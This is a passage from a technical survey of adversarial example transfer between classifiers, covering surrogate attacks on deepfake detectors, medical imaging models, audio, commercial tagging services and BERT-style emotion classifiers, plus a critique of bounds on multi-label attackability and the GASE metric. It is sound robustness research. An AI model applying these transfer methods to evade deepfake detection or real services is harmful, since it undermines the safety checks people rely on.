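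Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, separated the factors more cleanly, on a binary task. They trained 60 detectors, covering every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pre-training (ImageNet or face recognition) and five training sets. They then perturbed 2,000 fake images with a budget of 8/255 and measured success only on fakes that the victim had caught before the attack. Their attacks included AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, and CW-EOT, which uses a margin loss averaged over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. The table shows how much the success rate rises when surrogate and victim share one characteristic, with the other measured characteristics held fixed.

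| What the two models share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| exact architecture | +22.3 points | +13.5 points |
| pre-training | +9.4 points | +21.3 points |
| training data | +3.2 points | +19.0 points |
| only the broad family (convolutional or transformer) | +3.7 points | +7.1 points |

All eight effects are statistically significant, but their order depends on the attack. A tester who used only AutoAttack would conclude that training data hardly matters. Mamede and colleagues suggest that the two attacks exploit different similarities between models, although they didn't measure gradients. They also trained each detector only once, so the results don't show how much chance differences in training affect transfer.

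### Training data

Bortsova and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs the victim's own training images. They split each data set into two halves with no patients in common and trained the victim on one of them. They trained the surrogate on the same half, the other half, or a quarter of the data taken from the other half. All the models started from random weights.

| Surrogate | Retinal photographs (binary) | Chest X-rays (multi-label) | Lymph-node tissue (binary) |
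|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| same architecture, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| same architecture, other half | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| same architecture, quarter of the data | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| different architecture, same data | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| different architecture, other half | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| different architecture, quarter of the data | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

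When the attacker's model had the same architecture as the victim's, training it on other patients' images always weakened the attack. For the multi-label X-ray models, the loss of AUC fell from 0.27 to 0.19. But when the architectures differed, training on the victim's own X-rays made almost no difference (0.64 against 0.65). Keeping the training data private therefore adds little protection for an X-ray system with an unusual architecture, at least if the attacker can collect as many similar images.

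Bortsova and colleagues also attacked victim models trained on a tenth as many images as before, using surrogates trained on the other half of the data. The AUC of X-ray victims trained from scratch barely changed, going from 0.64 to 0.63, but this robustness is not useful because their AUC was already poor. Pre-trained X-ray victims fell from 0.69 to 0.58 when the surrogate had the same architecture. On the retinal photographs, pre-trained victims fell from 0.88 to 0.13, so a small private data set did not protect a model with public pre-training.

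For medical systems at risk of attack, Bortsova and colleagues recommend revealing less about the design and considering custom architectures, private data and random starting weights. They recommend these measures only as a supplement to explicit defences, and only if performance doesn't suffer much.

Mamede and colleagues' results suggest that keeping a detector secret offers limited protection. For each detector, they excluded every surrogate that had the same architecture or had trained on all of the detector's fake images. They counted a fake as successful if a perturbation from any remaining surrogate fooled the detector. The average success rate was 64.5%, compared with 7.2% for a typical single surrogate under AutoAttack and 19.5% under CW-EOT.

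The 64.5% is an upper bound because it is based on 60 to 80 attempts per image, depending on the detector, and an attacker without feedback wouldn't know which attempt to use. It also includes surrogates with the same pre-training as the victim, which was the most important shared factor under CW-EOT. Still, a low average over many surrogates is weak evidence that a victim is safe.

### Raw audio and spectrograms

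Two models can also receive the same input in different forms. An audio classifier may take the raw waveform or a mel spectrogram, which records the energy in each frequency band over time. The spectrogram discards the sound's phase, so a perturbation that mainly changes the phase may affect a waveform model but do little to a spectrogram model. In the first-order condition, this lowers the cosine between the models' gradients with respect to the sound.

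Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues tested transfer between five single-label models with 41 sound classes in *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (2019). Four models used mel spectrograms, and one, a DenseNet, used raw audio. Against the raw-audio model, perturbations from three of the spectrogram models had a success rate of 0%, and those from the fourth, also a DenseNet, had a rate of 0.20%. Perturbations from the raw-audio model had success rates between 0.61% and 3.05% against the spectrogram models. The highest rate between any two models was 9.96%. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that similar inputs and similar architectures both contribute to transfer.

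The evidence about architecture comes from a single perturbed audio file. Two attack methods applied to 246 files produced 492 perturbed files per surrogate, and 0.20% of 492 is one file.

The evidence about input representation is also weak, because the attacks were poorly suited to transfer. Both search for the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate, so they stop just past its decision boundary. Demontis and colleagues use the whole perturbation budget, since high-confidence errors on the surrogate transfer better. The two DenseNets were also more confident in their original predictions, averaging about 0.95 compared with 0.69 to 0.74 for the other models. If this confidence reflects larger margins, it could explain why both were hard to fool. With one of the two attacks, perturbations made on the raw-audio model transferred somewhat better than those made on the spectrogram DenseNet,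 possibly because they were almost five times as strong. Testing all the models at the same larger budget would give a fairer comparison.

### Classes that only one model has

An attacker may also have the wrong label list. In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) separately varied how many classes and how many training images the surrogate and victim shared. Both models were single-label classifiers with the same architecture, and each learned half of a data set's classes. The researchers kept the amount of training data constant and measured how much accuracy the victim lost on the shared classes. The table shows how this loss correlated with each kind of overlap.

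| Data set | Classes in full data set | Correlation with shared classes | Correlation with shared images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | 0.22 | 0.82 |

On CIFAR-10, attacks tended to work better when the models shared fewer images, and on CIFAR-100 when they shared fewer classes. One would expect the opposite, and Richards and colleagues have no explanation for these results. Part of the problem may be the attack budget of 0.3 per colour value (about 77 steps out of 255 if the values run from 0 to 1), which is far too large for the first-order condition to be reliable.

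Results also varied more between runs when the models shared few classes. Some of this variation probably comes from the test itself, because with only two shared classes, the whole measurement depends on which two the random draw selected.

To make the attack less dependent on the surrogate's class list, Richards and colleagues randomly masked some of the surrogate's class scores while computing the gradient. They averaged the gradient over 100 masks at each of 250 steps, which required 25,000 gradient calculations per image. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, this almost eliminated the effect of class overlap, and success then rose with the proportion of shared images. They propose running the masked attack with few shared classes and no shared images to estimate a lower bound on an attacker's success. This bound is not guaranteed, because it is based on a pattern observed on only a few data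 sets.

Class overlap may matter less for multi-label models. An attack on a single-label model has to make another class score highest, and the easiest such class on the surrogate may not exist on the victim. An attack on "bicycle" in a multi-label model doesn't need another label to win, although extra labels on the surrogate can still change its representation and therefore the gradient for "bicycle". This is an inference from how the models make decisions, and an experiment like the one by Richards and colleagues would have to confirm it.

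### Single-label surrogates against commercial services

Commercial vision services return several labels per image, and outsiders don't know their training data or complete label lists. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked four of these services in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, using single-label surrogates trained on ten ImageNet classes. They also tested gender classification, a binary task, on three of the services. They made 36,000 perturbed images for each task, using 180 combinations of surrogate and attack.

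Mao and colleagues first had to decide what counted as an error, because a service might return "sports" for a picture of a baseball, which is correct but doesn't match the surrogate's label. They went through each service's answers to the clean images and listed by hand the labels that fitted each class. For Google and AWS they ignored labels with confidence below 50%, and for Baidu and Alibaba those below 10%. They counted the original label as removed if no label fitting its class remained, and the surrogate's wrong label as added if a label fitting the wrong class appeared.

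The table gives the average results over the ResNet surrogates and the results of a separate test with random noise. In that test, Mao and colleagues drew random patterns that raised or lowered each colour value by 0.1, until one fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000.

| Service | Original label removed, average attack | Original label removed, selected random noise | Surrogate's wrong label added, average attack |
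|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 39.1% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 36.7% | 2.9% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 16.5% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 25.4% | 9.7% |

On all four services, random noise removed the original label more often than the average attack did. Mao and colleagues take this as evidence that the $L_2$ norm of a perturbation matters more for transfer than its largest single change. That may be true, but a random direction is nearly orthogonal to almost any gradient, so the noise probably worked by degrading the image, not by exploiting a weakness the services shared with the surrogate. The rates also include any images that a service mislabelled before the attack. They are therefore poor estimates of how well adversarial patterns transfer.

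Pre-training had a small, mixed effect. Using a pre-trained surrogate lowered the rate of removed labels by 1.8 percentage points but raised the rate of added wrong labels by 2.0 points. On gender classification, it raised both error rates, by 1.9 points for women and 1.3 points for men. Mao and colleagues conclude that it is extremely difficult to define how similar two models are.

The mixed result is less puzzling for a system that returns several labels. Removing "baseball" and adding "weapon" are separate flips, each with its own margin and cosine, so pre-training can help one and hinder the other. The result also doesn't contradict Bortsova and colleagues, because they controlled the pre-training of both models, whereas Mao and colleagues couldn't know how the services had trained theirs.

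S⁴ST later succeeded against commercial taggers, which suggests that the low rates for added labels were due to limits in the methods Mao and colleagues used. However, S⁴ST used different label choices and matching rules.

### Text models whose label sets vary

The surrogate doesn't even need to have the victim's labels. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, attacked three multi-label models that assign emotions to a text, so that one sentence may get "joy" and another "joy", "surprise" and "love". Their surrogate has a fixed list of three labels and always picks one. They build it as follows:

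- They send 50 texts to the victim and record the emotions it returns.
- A language model turns each text and its emotions into lists of numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorts these into three groups.
- They train the surrogate to predict the group from the text alone.

The attack then replaces words with synonyms to push the text toward the group furthest from its meaning. It stops when the surrogate's prediction changes or the text differs too much from the original. The idea is that moving a text from a broadly positive group to a negative one should remove the labels "joy", "surprise" and "love" together.

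With one attempt per text, the victim models dropped an average of 40.7% of the labels they had originally returned. The drop was largest on DistilBERT with Twitter messages (52.9%) and smallest on RoBERTa with film reviews (29.3%). This measure does not count new labels, so an output that keeps "joy" and adds "anger" is scored as undamaged.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the clustered surrogate with another multi-label model that had the victim's label set and was trained on the same emotion data, the share of dropped labels was lower by an average of 26 percentage points. This is limited evidence that shared labels and training data are unnecessary, because only the clustered surrogate had learned from the victim's outputs, and its attacks also changed the texts slightly more.

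The share of dropped labels rose from 35.8% with two groups to 46.6% with four. If broad categories were the reason for the success, fewer groups should have worked at least as well. The altered texts also became less similar to the originals as the number of groups rose, so larger changes to the text may explain much of the gain.

The surrogate may also have learned little, since training on 50 texts in batches of 32 for three rounds updates its weights only six times, which is very few for a network with 12 layers. Some of the labels might have disappeared after almost any change of wording. Replacing the same number of words with randomly chosen synonyms would show how much of the 40.7% depends on the surrogate.

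## Why one perturbation flips several correlated labels

A perturbation that works on the victim model may flip one label or a dozen, depending on how the victim's labels relate to one another. This section therefore covers only cross-label transfer. In their 2021 paper, Yang and colleagues turn their drawing of two boundaries into a theorem and conclude that there is a dilemma, because the alignment that makes a multi-label classifier accurate also makes it easier to attack. The geometric argument is sound for linear classifiers, but the argument that alignment improves accuracy is much weaker.

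### What attackability counts

Write each true label $y_j$ as +1 (present) or −1 (absent) and set every threshold to 0, so that decision $j$ is right when $y_j h_j(x) > 0$. For any set $T$ of labels, let $r_T$ be the shortest perturbation that makes the decisions in $T$ wrong and all others right:

$$r_T = \arg\min_r \|r\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_j h_j(x+r) \le 0 \ (j \in T), \quad y_j h_j(x+r) > 0 \ (j \notin T).$$

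Attackability is the size of the largest set that fits the budget, averaged over inputs:

$$C^*(\mathcal D) = \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{T:\,\|r_T\|_p \le \varepsilon} |T|\Big].$$

In the earlier example with model A and a budget of 1.2, the input contributes 1 if the weight vectors are at right angles and 2 if they are 20° apart. With a budget of 1.5, it contributes 2 at either angle, because the perturbation can cross both boundaries.

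The definition compares the model's decisions with the true labels, not with its earlier output, so attackability with a budget of zero is the average number of labels the model already gets wrong. Attackability is hard to compute exactly because the problem is NP-hard, and even 16 labels have 65,536 possible sets. Yang and colleagues estimate it with a greedy search called GASE.

### The risk bound and its three factors

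The theorem replaces the count of wrong labels with the hinge loss, which is easier to analyse:

$$\ell(W,z) = \sum_{j=1}^m \max\{0,\ 1 - y_j h_j(x)\}, \qquad z = (x,y).$$

A label adds nothing to the hinge loss if its score is on the correct side of the decision boundary by at least 1. It adds 1 at the boundary and more on the wrong side. Every wrong label therefore adds at least 1, so an upper bound on the hinge loss under attack is also an upper bound on the number of wrong labels.

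Let $R(\varepsilon)$ be the expected worst hinge loss within the budget on new inputs, and $R^{emp}(\varepsilon)$ the same quantity on the $n$ training examples. For a linear classifier $h(x) = Wx$, Yang and colleagues prove that

$$R(\varepsilon) \le R^{emp}(\varepsilon) + \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\mathrm{CMI}\cdot \mathbb E_z\Big[\sup_{W}\big(\ell(W,z) + C_{W,z}\,\varepsilon\big)^2\Big]},$$

$$R^{emp}(\varepsilon) \le R^{emp}(0) + \mathbb E\Big[\sup_W \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n C_{W,z_i}\,\varepsilon\Big].$$

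The three factors are the budget ε, the quantity $C_{W,z}$, and the conditional mutual information (CMI), which measures how much information the learned classifier contains about its training data. The supremum runs over every weight matrix that the training method could produce. The result is therefore a guarantee about the training method, and a single model may be much safer than the worst one the method could produce.

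### The longest sum of signed weights

The definition of $C_{W,z}$ is

$$C_{W,z} = \max_{b_1,\dots,b_m \in \{0,1\}} \Big\| \sum_{j=1}^m b_j\, y_j\, w_j \Big\|_2 .$$

$C_{W,z}$ is the length of the longest vector we can get by multiplying each label's weight vector by +1 or −1 according to the true label, then adding up any subset of the results.

A perturbation $r$ of length at most ε changes $y_j h_j$ by $y_j w_j \cdot r$, and a label's hinge loss rises by at most the amount that $y_j h_j$ falls. Let $b_j$ be 1 for the labels that the perturbation hurts and 0 for the others. The total loss then rises by at most $-r \cdot \sum_j b_j y_j w_j$, which is no more than ε times the length of the vector $\sum_j b_j y_j w_j$.

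With two weight vectors of length 1, $C_{W,z}$ is $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ if they are at right angles and 2 if their signed versions point the same way. With 16 labels, the values are 4 and 16. The next table compares these arrangements for an input on which every label's score is on the correct side by exactly 1. The middle row has four groups of four labels, with signed weight vectors that point the same way within each group and are at right angles between groups.

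| 16 weight vectors of length 1 | $C_{W,z}$ | Highest hinge loss, budget 1 | Most labels flipped, budget 1 | Budget that flips all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all at right angles | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| four aligned groups of four | 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| all aligned | 16 | 16 | 16 | 1 |

Here the bound on the loss is exact, and alignment has the effect Yang and colleagues describe. But the loss understates that effect. It is four times as high for aligned labels as for labels at right angles, while the number of labels an attack can flip is 16 times as high. When the labels are at right angles, the attack that maximises the loss lowers every score by 0.25 and flips no labels.

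The signs in the formula matter as much as the angles. Suppose two weight vectors are 20° apart. If the input has both labels or neither, the signed vectors are also 20° apart and $C_{W,z}$ is 1.97. If it has only one, the signed vectors are 160° apart and the longest sum is a single vector, of length 1. In that case, pushing the present label toward "no" also pushes the absent label further toward "no", which is already its correct answer. Alignment is therefore most dangerous when the labels are correlated. The average $C_{W,z}$ is 1.87 when the labels agree on 90% of inputs, but only 1.48 when they agree on half, hardly more than the 1.41 for vectors at right angles.

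Yang and colleagues treat strong negative correlation as being as dangerous as strong positive correlation, and measure alignment as the larger of $\cos\langle w_j, w_k\rangle$ and $\cos\langle -w_j, w_k\rangle$. This is misleading for rare labels. For example, two objects might each appear in 7% of photographs, about the average for a VOC label, and never appear together. Their weight vectors might be 160° apart, which scores 0.94 on this measure. But 86% of photographs contain neither object, and on those an attack that adds one label makes the other harder to add, so $C_{W,z}$ is 1. It is 1.97 only on the 14% that contain one of the objects, where an attack can easily swap that object's label for the other. The average is 1.14, lower than for a pair at right angles.

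### The claimed dilemma

The accuracy half of the argument uses conditional mutual information (CMI), which Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020) introduced in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*. The definition starts with $2n$ examples arranged in $n$ pairs, where a coin toss for each pair decides which example goes into the training set. CMI is the information that the trained model reveals about the coin tosses to someone who knows all the pairs. It is zero if the model does not depend on its training data and $n$ bits if the model reveals every toss. A low CMI guarantees that the model does about as well on new data as on its training data.

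Yang and colleagues bound CMI by a sum of two entropies:

$$\mathrm{CMI} \le \mathrm{ent}(w_1,\dots,w_m) + \mathrm{ent}(\mathcal D_1,\dots,\mathcal D_m).$$

Yang and colleagues reason that a classifier that captures label correlation has aligned weight vectors, which leave less uncertainty about $W$ and so lower CMI. With no attacker, the bound on expected loss falls too. Under attack, the same alignment raises $C_{W,z}$. Controlling alignment would then let a developer trade clean accuracy for robustness, and Yang and colleagues measured such a trade-off on the Creepware apps.

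The inequality can't support this argument. In the proof, the second entropy term is the entropy of all $2n$ examples, so it exceeds $n$ bits if a single example has more than half a bit. A yes-or-no value that is "yes" 11% of the time already has half a bit, and a photograph or an app description has vastly more. So on any realistic data set, the right-hand side is larger than $n$ bits, the maximum CMI for any classifier, whatever the angles between its weights.

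Steinke and Zakynthinou show that CMI never exceeds the entropy of the learned model alone. This bound removes the data term, but it still doesn't connect accuracy with alignment. Entropy measures how unpredictable the weights are from one training set to the next. If training always produces $w_2 = w_1$, the pair has the entropy of $w_1$ alone. If training instead always produces $w_2$ by rotating $w_1$ through 90° in a plane, the entropy is the same, but $C_{W,z}$ is 1.41 instead of 2. In both cases each vector determines the other, so low entropy does not require alignment.

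Even if one grants the link, it helps less than it seems to. Consider $m$ unit weight vectors, each with entropy $H$, and let CMI equal the entropy of the weights. For independent vectors at right angles, the entropy is $mH$ and $C_{W,z}$ is $\sqrt m$. For identical signed vectors, they are $H$ and $m$. The second term of the risk bound, with $\ell$ as the clean loss, becomes

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2H}{n}}\,\big(\sqrt m\,\ell + m\varepsilon\big) \ \text{ at right angles}, \qquad \sqrt{\tfrac{2H}{n}}\,\big(\ell + m\varepsilon\big) \ \text{ when aligned}.$$

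The part that depends on the budget is the same for both classifiers, because lower entropy cancels the higher $C_{W,z}$. All the extra adversarial risk comes from the training-data term, where alignment raises the perturbation's contribution from $\sqrt m\,\varepsilon$ to $m\varepsilon$. With few training examples, the aligned classifier could have the lower total bound under attack.

A small gap between training and test performance doesn't make a model accurate. A model that answers "no" to everything has a CMI of zero. A small gap is also hard to guarantee. For a loss between 0 and 1, Steinke and Zakynthinou bound the gap by $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{CMI}/n}$, with CMI in nats. Yang and colleagues trained on half of the 966 Creepware apps. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 with those 483 examples would require a CMI under about 3.5 bits, so the model could reveal no more than three of its training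 apps.

Loose bounds are a general problem with this kind of analysis. *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2023) lists slow convergence among the bounds' main deficiencies and cites convex optimisation problems where they may not shrink to zero. It also notes that such bounds have tracked the real generalisation error of deep networks quite well. They can therefore be informative when someone computes the information for a particular model, but the entropy argument doesn't do this.

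### A classifier that gains on both counts

A classifier may or may not need aligned weight vectors to be accurate, depending on the features. If a data set has one noiseless feature per label, the perfect classifier predicts each label from its own feature. Its weight vectors are orthogonal however strongly the labels correlate, so perfect accuracy doesn't require alignment in this case.

Label correlation becomes useful when the features are noisy. Suppose two labels, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, agree on 90% of inputs, and each has one feature equal to the label plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Predicting each label from its own feature alone is correct 84% of the time. A least-squares fit uses both features for both labels, with weights (0.405, 0.238) and (0.238, 0.405), and raises the accuracy for each label to 89%. The two weight vectors are only 29° apart.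 So far, this matches what Yang and colleagues describe.

But the aligned classifier isn't easier to attack. Take an input with both labels and, for simplicity, no noise.

| | Weights at right angles | Weights 29° apart |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy per label | 84% | 89% |
| $C_{W,z}$ with weights scaled to length 1 | 1.41 | 1.94 |
| budget that flips one label | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| budget that flips both labels | 1.41 | 1.41 |

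With a budget of 1.2, the attacker can flip one label of the right-angle classifier but none of the aligned classifier's. The aligned classifier is less attackable because it uses both features, which puts the input further from each boundary. Cross-label transfer is still easier on the aligned classifier, since an attacker who has flipped one label needs only another 0.04 of budget to flip the second.

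The aligned classifier is weaker on the 10% of inputs where the labels disagree. A budget of 0.36 flips one label there, compared with 1.00 for the right-angle classifier. But the aligned classifier is still less attackable over all inputs, noise included. At a budget of 1.2, its attackability is at most 0.94 labels, compared with about 1.1 for the right-angle classifier.

This is one invented data set, and it doesn't contradict the trade-off on Creepware, which has 16 labels and far more features. It does show that the dilemma isn't mathematically necessary, even for a linear classifier. $C_{W,z}$ leaves out the margins, and anything that makes a model more accurate may also widen them. Yang and colleagues recognise this limitation when they discuss using $C_{W,z}$ as a training penalty. Their gradient-based score, SAE, accounts for the margins.

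A defender can also use label correlation without aligning any decision boundaries. The consistency check in *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* uses only the classifier's final yes-or-no predictions and doesn't change its weights.

### From linear classifiers to deep networks

The proof sets $\mathrm{Rep}(x) = x$, so the weights act directly on the input. Yang and colleagues state that the conclusion also holds for feed-forward networks, but they don't prove it. Extending the proof is difficult because an attacker changes the input, not the representation. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the representation with respect to the input, the input gradient of label $j$ is $J^\top w_j$, and the angles between these gradients can be completely different from the angles between the weight vectors.

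For example, let the final-layer weights of two labels be the orthogonal vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Suppose the first coordinate of the representation is ten times as sensitive to the input as the second, and the two respond to orthogonal input directions. The input gradients are then proportional to $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$, which are only 11° apart. One small perturbation could therefore flip both labels, even though they look unrelated in the final layer.

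A separate analysis supports the geometric half of the argument for deep networks, at least for very small perturbations. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, consider a network that shares one representation among $M$ tasks, and an attacker who tries to raise the average loss over all of them. They measure vulnerability by the length of the gradient of that average loss. If every pair of task gradients has the same correlation $\rho$, their theorem reduces to

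$$\text{vulnerability} \propto \sqrt{\frac{1 + (M-1)\rho}{M}} .$$

With 16 tasks, this is 0.25 for uncorrelated gradients, 0.73 for a correlation of 0.5 and 1 for identical gradients. Multiplying by 16, to sum the losses instead of averaging them, gives 4, 11.7 and 16. The values 4 and 16 equal $C_{W,z}$ for 16 labels at right angles and 16 aligned labels, respectively.

The two groups emphasise opposite results of the same arithmetic. Mao, Gupta and colleagues emphasise that adding tasks makes a joint attack harder, because the average damage per task falls unless the tasks are identical. Yang and colleagues count total damage, and since their attacker may leave any label out of the sum, adding a label can never lower $C_{W,z}$. Likewise, a tester who reports the share of labels flipped could disagree with one who reports the number about whether a longer label list is safer.

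The theorem for tasks also relies on a questionable assumption, that the task gradients average to zero because the network has finished training. Training brings the gradient with respect to the weights close to zero, but that doesn't imply that the gradients with respect to the input average to zero. But the researchers did test the prediction on a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, treating each pixel as a task. As they attacked more randomly chosen pixels at once, the gradient of the average loss became smaller.

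Their training experiments are also evidence against a strict dilemma. Networks that learned several related tasks together, such as segmentation and depth estimation, resisted attacks better than single-task networks. Segmentation overlap under attack was up to 7 points higher when the attacker targeted every task and up to 6 points higher when the attacker targeted only the main one, and performance on clean images mostly did not drop. However, these tasks are very different from yes-or-no labels, and the experiments did not include a comparison with a multi-label network whose labels had been decoupled.

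### Low rank, weight size and weight direction

Yang and colleagues seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in their earlier paper on attackability. They proved a different risk bound and interpreted it as a reason to give the weight matrix a low rank. Rank is the number of independent directions among the weight vectors, so sixteen vectors have rank 16 if they are at right angles but only rank 1 if they are aligned. Yang and colleagues therefore seem to recommend the alignment that they warn against in the later paper.

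The earlier bound uses a squared-error loss, $\|y - h(x)\|_2$. Let $k$ be the rank of $W$ and $\|W\|$ its spectral norm, the most that $W$ can stretch any input of length 1. Let $B$ cap the length of the inputs and $S$ cap the spectral norm. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected loss under attack is at most

$$R^{emp}(0) + \max(\|W\|,1)\,\varepsilon + 96\sqrt{\frac{BSk(1+BS)}{n}} + \frac{12\sqrt\pi\,\max(\|W\|,1)(m+2B)}{\sqrt n} + (m+BS)\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

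The perturbation budget ε multiplies only the spectral norm. Rank appears only in the term that limits overfitting, which is the same with or without an attacker. Under this bound, a low rank therefore helps the classifier generalise but gives no specific protection against perturbations.

The spectral norm and $C_{W,z}$ are closely related. The sum inside $C_{W,z}$ is $W^\top$ applied to a vector of at most $m$ entries, each +1 or −1, so

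$$C_{W,z} \le \sqrt m\,\|W\| .$$

Both extreme 16-label examples meet this limit exactly. The next table varies the length of the weights as well as their direction. Yang and colleagues penalised the nuclear norm of $W$, the sum of its singular values, to reduce the rank.

| 16 weight vectors | Rank | Spectral norm | Nuclear norm | $C_{W,z}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right angles, length 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 | 4 |
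| aligned, length 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| right angles, length 0.25 | 16 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| aligned, length 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

If the weights keep their length, the two papers agree. With $B = 1$, going from right angles to full alignment lowers the rank term from $543/\sqrt n$ to $429/\sqrt n$, but it raises the budget term from ε to 4ε and the next term from $383/\sqrt n$ to $1{,}532/\sqrt n$. The earlier paper's bound is therefore smaller at right angles, despite the higher rank. If the spectral norm stays at 1 instead, the aligned weights must shrink to a quarter of their length. $C_{W,z}$ is then 4 for both arrangements, and the lower rank makes alignment safer.

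Some alignment between labels is unavoidable at low rank. With 16 unit vectors and a rank of 4, the average squared cosine between different labels can't be below 0.2, the value for four groups of four aligned vectors, with the groups at right angles to each other. At rank 1, every signed vector points in one of two opposite directions. Even with eight in each direction, $C_{W,z}$ is 8, twice its value when all 16 vectors are at right angles. A low-rank classifier has to make up for this with shorter weights or wider margins.

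A penalty can lower the nuclear norm from 16 to 4 either by aligning the labels, which raises $C_{W,z}$ to 16, or by shortening the weights, which lowers $C_{W,z}$ to 1. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, a stronger nuclear-norm penalty reduced the number of labels that GASE could flip, and it had more effect than adversarial training. We can't tell from this result whether low rank was the cause, because the paper doesn't report the changes in lengths and angles separately.

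Shortening the weights helps only if training keeps the scores at least 1 on the right side, because an input's distance to the boundary is its score divided by the length of the weight vector. Dividing every weight by four also divides every score by four, so the distances and attackability don't change. A penalty that is too strong makes it impossible to keep the scores that high with shorter weights. On Creepware, the strongest penalty cut micro-F1 on clean data from 0.76 to 0.47, although the bound would favour low rank there too if the training loss stayed the same.

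Neither bound is tight enough to predict such numbers. With 483 training apps and unit-length weights and inputs, the rank term alone is about 25 when the weights are at right angles and 20 when they are aligned, while a classifier that gives every label a score of 0 has a loss of 4.

The earlier paper's theorem for deep networks replaces the spectral norm with the product of all the layers' spectral norms and factors for the activation functions. Ten layers that can each double a change would multiply the budget by 1,024. The proof also assumes bounded activations such as the sigmoid, whereas Inception-V3, the network in the experiments, uses unbounded ones. Yang and colleagues penalised only Inception-V3's final layer, although the theorem includes the rank of every layer.

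Compressing a network can lower the rank of its layers while making their largest singular values grow. *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints* (2023) reports that low-rank networks can be less robust than full ones because their singular values grow very large to make up for the missing parameters. It proposes keeping all the singular values in a narrow band. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that, in one layer of a VGG16 network, compression cut the number of singular values from 128 to 64 but raised the largest from 1.86 to 2.78, so the layer could amplify a perturbation by 49% more than before.

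In contrast, *Decomposed Trust* (2025) found that low-rank language models lost less accuracy under attack than the originals. The paper attributes this to the removal of small singular values, which reduces the ratio of the largest to the smallest. The results may be compatible, because removing small singular values from a finished matrix leaves the largest one unchanged, whereas training a network at low rank allows the largest one to grow. None of the three papers measured angles between labels, so their results concern the size of the weights and not cross-label transfer. A developer who lowers the rank of a multi-label classifier would also need to check the angles.

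## Scoring a model's attackability from its gradients

The angles between labels help explain why one perturbation flips several of them, but a tester also needs to measure how attackable a particular trained model is. Yang and colleagues proposed two metrics to measure cross-label transfer within one model. GASE (Greedy Attack Space Expansion) attacks the model repeatedly at a fixed budget and estimates how many labels can flip. SAE (Soft Attackability Estimator) uses only the scores and gradients at the unperturbed input, so it requires no attacks or budget.

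### Why counting the flips is hard

For a linear classifier with a threshold of 0, a perturbation $r$ flips a correct label $j$ when

$$-y_j\,w_j\cdot r \ \ge\ y_j h_j(x).$$

Each label contributes one such inequality, and attackability is the largest number of them that a single $r$ within the budget can satisfy. Checking a given set of labels is easy, but choosing the set is hard because different labels may require $r$ to point in different directions. Even without a budget, finding the largest set of linear inequalities that can hold together is NP-hard and hard to approximate, as *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009) points out. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

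Consider the special case of an input so close to every boundary that only the direction of $r$ matters. Label $j$ flips if $r$ is less than 90° from the vector $-y_j w_j$, so the attacker needs to find the hemisphere that contains the most of these vectors. *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* (2019) studies the same problem in a model of how a campaigner can win over the most people. It proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee finding a hemisphere with noticeably more than half the vectors, even when some hemisphere contains nearly all of them. An attacker can easily get half by trying any direction and its opposite.

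These results are about long label lists. For a linear classifier, checking each of Creepware's 65,536 possible label sets means solving a small convex problem. Doing this for the roughly 193 test apps would take 12.6 million problems, or about three and a half hours at a millisecond each. The exact answer could therefore have been computed for this data set, and it would have shown how close GASE comes. COCO's 80 labels give about $10^{24}$ sets, and in a deep network even a single set is difficult because the boundaries curve.

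### GASE adds one label at a time

GASE takes an input with its true labels, a trained classifier and a budget. It starts with an empty set $S$ and no perturbation, then repeats three steps:

1. For every label outside $S$, compute $d_j = |y_j h_j(x+r)| \,/\, \|\nabla h_j(x+r)\|_2$.
2. Add a label with one of the smallest values of $d_j$ to $S$, choosing at random among the lowest.
3. Run a targeted attack that flips all the labels in $S$ with as small a perturbation as possible, and make this the new $r$.

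The search stops when $r$ reaches the budget or $S$ contains every label. It returns $S$, and the average size of $S$ over many inputs is the estimate of attackability.

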